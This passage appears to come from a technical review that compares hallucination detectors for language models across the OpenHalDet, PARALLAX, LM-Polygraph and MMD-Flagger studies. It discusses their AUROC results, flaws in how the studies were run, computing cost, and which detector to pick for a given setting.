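Li and colleagues released the OpenHalDet benchmark in June 2026. It tests 16 detectors on answers from four main models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with labels from GPT-4o-mini. None of the detectors uses a semantic graph or an attention Laplacian. The most similar detectors, semantic entropy and EigenScore, both did poorly. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

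| Task | SAPLMA | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Summaries | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics (2) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Science theorems | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
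| Code (2) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Tool calls | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

SAPLMA, a trained probe, beats perplexity in every row but the last. Perplexity is still a strong baseline, since it needs neither training nor extra samples. It reaches 0.83 on tool calls, so a detector specialised for them should at least beat that. Summaries are the hardest task, and no detector exceeded 0.68 on them with this model.

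The ranking also depends on the model. These are the averages over all 17 datasets.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| PRISM | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation, similar to P(True) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
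| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MIND is a hidden-state probe that its developers designed to learn without human labels. Li and colleagues instead trained both MIND and the semantic entropy probe on the right-or-wrong labels, so both are ordinary supervised probes in this comparison. MIND's good results are therefore not evidence that a probe can do without labels.

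Seven of the datasets also have results for Llama-3.3-70B, and the methods rank in a similar order. The averages are 0.80 for MIND, 0.74 for self-evaluation, 0.72 for perplexity, 0.63 for EigenScore and 0.62 for semantic entropy.

### Why semantic entropy did poorly

Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 in OpenHalDet. The choice of tasks explains part of the gap. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy scores 0.71 to 0.79 on TriviaQA, which both studies used, but it is near chance on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B. This is probably because two long solutions rarely entail each other even when they reach the same result.

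The implementation may also weaken the score because it weights each sample by its total probability, without correcting for length. If two samples disagree and have log probabilities of −20 and −26, their weights are 0.998 and 0.002, and the entropy is only 0.02 nats, almost as if the model had given a single answer. Counting the two samples equally would give 0.69 nats. Long answers can easily differ this much in total probability, so the discrete version might have done better on them.

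### Reversed scores and small test sets

No AUROC in OpenHalDet's main table is below 0.5, which is suspicious given how many of the detectors are weak. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used the full test set to choose the direction of the scores. In effect, they reversed a detector's scores whenever its AUROC would have been below 0.5, so 0.45 became 0.55, as in the transfer test by Orgad and colleagues.

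Reversal inflates the results most when the test set is small. The HumanEval code test has only 33 answers for Llama-3.2-3B, and the reported AUROCs are consistent with a split of 10 answers in one class and 23 in the other. With that split, a random score would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 after reversal.

A similar calculation suggests that Qwen3-14B made only five errors on about 140 arithmetic problems from SVAMP. Self-evaluation's AUROC of 0.9985 there is less impressive given so few errors. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the figures fit a test set with just 64 pairs of one error and one correct answer, yet this dataset counts as much in the average as TriviaQA.

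Some entries also look like mistakes. HaloScope, another hidden-state detector, has identical AUROCs for the two small Llama models on nine datasets. Length-normalised entropy matches perplexity exactly on 13 of 17 datasets for Qwen3-8B, probably because the code uses the main answer's token probabilities when those of the samples are missing.

Small differences between averages are therefore unreliable, but some larger ones are reliable. For example, on HotpotQA with Llama-3.2-3B (996 test answers), SAPLMA's 95% confidence interval is 0.74 to 0.81, while perplexity's is 0.60 to 0.68.

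### Computing cost

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B with one Nvidia H800 GPU. They used up to 100 examples from each of four datasets and included the time to prepare each detector's inputs.

| Detector | Extra tokens generated per answer | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | 3 | 10.9 |
| Self-evaluation | 68 | 174 |
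| EigenScore | 224 | 434 |
| Semantic entropy | 224 | 444 |

Generating the samples takes nearly all the time for the last two methods. Length-normalised entropy uses the same samples with almost no further calculation and still takes 435 seconds. The paper's table also lists SAR, a sampling method, at 5.1 seconds, but this figure seems to exclude the sampling time.

The time per answer doesn't include the work of labeling training answers. In the timing runs, SAPLMA had at most 60 training answers per dataset, and its AUROC averaged 0.58, compared with 0.725 on the same four datasets in the full benchmark. Perplexity averaged 0.77 in the timing runs. These figures are rough, with about 20 test answers per dataset, but they suggest that perplexity is the safer choice when labels are scarce.

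### PARALLAX

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026) compares 22 methods on six datasets. It tests all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on 11 other open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu mainly criticize the test data. In four of the six datasets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a false one, so a detector could use differences in wording to tell them apart. A baseline that compares only the texts, without access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the answers in the prompt. When the model wrote its own answers, the AUROC fell to 0.62.

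The formula printed for the text baseline cannot produce these results, because it compares the false answer with the reference and so gives both answers to a question the same score. The code must compute something else, perhaps the similarity between the answer being tested and the reference. The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is better evidence of the problem because it doesn't depend on this baseline.

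Some studies that use HaluEval avoid the flaw. When Binkowski and colleagues tested LapEigvals, they took only the questions from HaluEval and had the models write the answers. OpenHalDet did the same.

Three trained probes did best on the two datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used for all 12 models. These are the mean AUROCs.

| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.706 | 0.879 |
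| DRIFT | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT without layer differences | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SelfCheckGPT with 10 samples | 0.539 | 0.557 |

DRIFT trains a logistic regression on the differences between hidden states from four of the model's upper layers. A simpler probe, which dates from 2023, uses the hidden states themselves and does at least as well.

The wording in HaluBench may also contain clues. The paper reports a text baseline near 0.50 on HaluBench in one place but 0.77 in the main table. Some of the probes' success could come from such clues.

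The poor results for sampling methods are also hard to interpret. EigenScore has an AUROC of exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets. According to an appendix, all generation used temperature 0, which would make the ten samples identical and leave nothing to compare. This may explain the failure, but a probe trained on the variation among ten samples scored 0.82 on HaluBench, which would be impossible if the samples never varied.

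PARALLAX has other internal contradictions:

- The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table gives 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for the probe on variation among samples.
- DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.
- The paper describes TruthfulQA both as a dataset with answers in the prompt and as one where the model answers freely.

The 0.78 result matters most because, if correct, it would contradict Hussain and Kantarcioglu's description of RAGTruth as an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use internal states.

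### The conflict over RAGTruth

RAGTruth tests whether answers agree with a source text in the prompt. OpenHalDet reports an AUROC of 0.78 for SAPLMA on RAGTruth with Llama-3.1-8B, while PARALLAX reports 0.46 with Llama-3.3-70B. Both studies call their dataset RAGTruth, but they differ in most other respects.

| | OpenHalDet | PARALLAX |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the answers | The tested model | Earlier models, whose answers come with the dataset |
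| Labels | GPT-4o-mini | Human annotators |
| Tested models | Four, with 3 to 14 billion parameters | Llama-3.3-70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight |
| Form of SAPLMA | Small neural network on the final layer | Logistic regression on a layer chosen by cross-validation |
| AUROC of SAPLMA | 0.70–0.78 | 0.46 |
| AUROC of token probabilities | 0.62–0.74 | 0.52 |

Sampling error cannot explain the gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers, 153 of them in the rarer class, and held out 100 for testing. With a test set of that size, the 95% confidence interval around 0.46 is about 0.34 to 0.58. Their published intervals for other datasets are narrow enough to be consistent with testing on all the answers, probably through cross-validation, which would narrow the interval here to about 0.41 to 0.51. Reversing the score would raise 0.46 only to 0.54.

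Token probabilities (last row) need no training, yet they also do much worse in PARALLAX, so the classifier is probably not the main cause of the lower scores. Compression to 4 bits is also an unlikely cause, because SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench with the same compressed model.

A plausible explanation is that Llama-3.3-70B was reading answers by other models. Its probabilities and hidden states then reflect its own assessment of the text, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. Manakul and colleagues got weak results when they used LLaMA's probabilities for GPT-3's text, which supports this explanation. But the probes of Obeso and colleagues did work on other models' text, so this remains a conjecture.

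The labels could also contribute, because a probe trained and tested on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts can learn the judge's biases, such as a bias against long answers, and score higher by predicting them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to collect human labels for answers that the tested model generated itself, then score the same probe against both the human labels and GPT-4o-mini's.

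### Outside tests of graph methods

LM-Polygraph, by Vashurin and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of methods that build graphs over sampled answers. It measures the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) on question answering, translation and summarization. Its main models are Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, both without instruction tuning.

The answer's length made a large difference. The values below combine both models and all tasks.

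| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Average word overlap among samples (ROUGE-L) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Eigenvalue sum, entailment weights | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Degree measure, entailment weights | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
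| Degree measure, contradiction weights | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The answer's own probability works best for the shortest answers, such as the letters of multiple-choice questions. Graphs with entailment weights work best for long answers, where semantic entropy does much worse. The eigenvalue sum and the degree measure perform almost equally throughout, so a builder can use the degree measure and skip computing the eigenvalues. The choice of similarity measure matters far more than the choice between those two, as Lin and colleagues also found, and contradiction weights fail on long answers.

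The test may favor the graphs in two ways. It measures answer quality with AlignScore, a consistency model that resembles the NLI model behind the edge weights. The table also mixes tasks, so a score can improve its ranking if it varies with the task an answer comes from. But these features don't easily explain the gap of 0.19 between the degree measure and semantic entropy on the longest answers, because both methods use the same samples and rely on entailment.

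In a separate test of text-only methods, Vashurin and colleagues added GPT-4o-mini and used instruction-tuned versions of the other two models. The eigenvalue sum, the degree measure and eccentricity did best on average, but stated confidence did better than all three on multiple-choice questions. P(True) was often no better than random with the two base models, whereas self-evaluation did well with Qwen3 in OpenHalDet. The newer, instruction-tuned models may be better at grading their own answers.

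In a much smaller test, the results varied widely between datasets. *MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) introduced a detector that compares an answer with samples at ten temperatures. The paper also tested several older methods, with these AUROCs.

| Method | MUCH, three models | TriviaQA, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.42–0.57 | 0.83 |
| Eccentricity | 0.53–0.57 | – |
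| EigenScore, last token | 0.40–0.58 | 0.79 |
| MMD-Flagger, best single version | 0.62–0.74 | 0.59 |

MUCH is a multilingual set of answers with a label for each part of the text. Mitsuzawa and Garreau counted an answer as hallucinated only if more than half of it was false, so an answer with 40% false content counted as correct. This makes the test harder and less useful. Kernel Language Entropy also relied on an NLI model trained mainly for English. These choices may account for some of the near-chance results, so TriviaQA is probably the fairer test of Kernel Language Entropy. The best version of MMD-Flagger on MUCH varies by model, and choosing it after seeing the results overstates the method's performance.

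*MMD-Flagger* also uses LapEigvals features, but without the classifier that the original method trains. With these features, its detector had an AUROC of 0.51 on TriviaQA. Because LapEigvals relies on its classifier, this result does not show how well the full method works. The other outside results come from developers of rival detectors, some of whom changed the method. So no neutral group has yet trained LapEigvals and SinkProbe as published and compared them with SAPLMA on the same answers.

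### Reasoning models and frontier models

There is little evidence on how well these methods work with reasoning models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu included two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On HaluBench, SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.79 with the 7-billion-parameter model, its lowest across the 12 models, and 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, close to its average. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.52 and 0.64, respectively. But HaluBench supplies the answers and their labels, so this test doesn't show whether a probe can find errors in a long reasoning trace that the model writes itself.

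None of these comparisons includes a current frontier model. White-box detectors could only work on closed frontier models through a second, open model. The evidence for text-based methods is somewhat newer and includes tests by Bouchard and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro and by ffrench-Constant and colleagues on Claude Opus 4.6.

### Choosing a detector

The choices below are only starting points, and all of them need some labeled answers for the threshold and the length baseline.

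| Access and task | Labels for training | Extra computation per answer | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, multiple choice | None | One short request | Stated confidence | Overconfidence, especially in small models |
| Text only, short answers | None | 5–10 samples and an NLI model | Degree measure with entailment weights | Errors that the model repeats |
| Text only, long answers | None | 5–10 samples and a check of each claim | Average entailment for each claim | Missed claims and repeated errors |
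| Token probabilities, small budget | None | Almost none | Perplexity or answer probability | Uncertainty about wording, and long answers |
| Token probabilities, capable model | None | One extra request | P(True) | Large differences between models |
| Hidden states, few labels | Fewer than about 250 | Almost none | Perplexity | The same as for token probabilities |
| Hidden states, enough labels | About 250 or more from the application | One pass at most | Linear probe or SAPLMA | Failure on new kinds of question |
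| Attention maps, enough labels | Several hundred or more | One pass that stores the maps | SinkProbe, compared with a hidden-state probe | No neutral large-scale test |
| Any access, costly errors | A validation set for the thresholds | A second model on some or all answers | Cross-checking with another model | Errors that both models share |
| Source text in the prompt | None | One check against the source | A fact-checking model such as MiniCheck | Errors in the source |

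Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 labels. Other tasks may need more.
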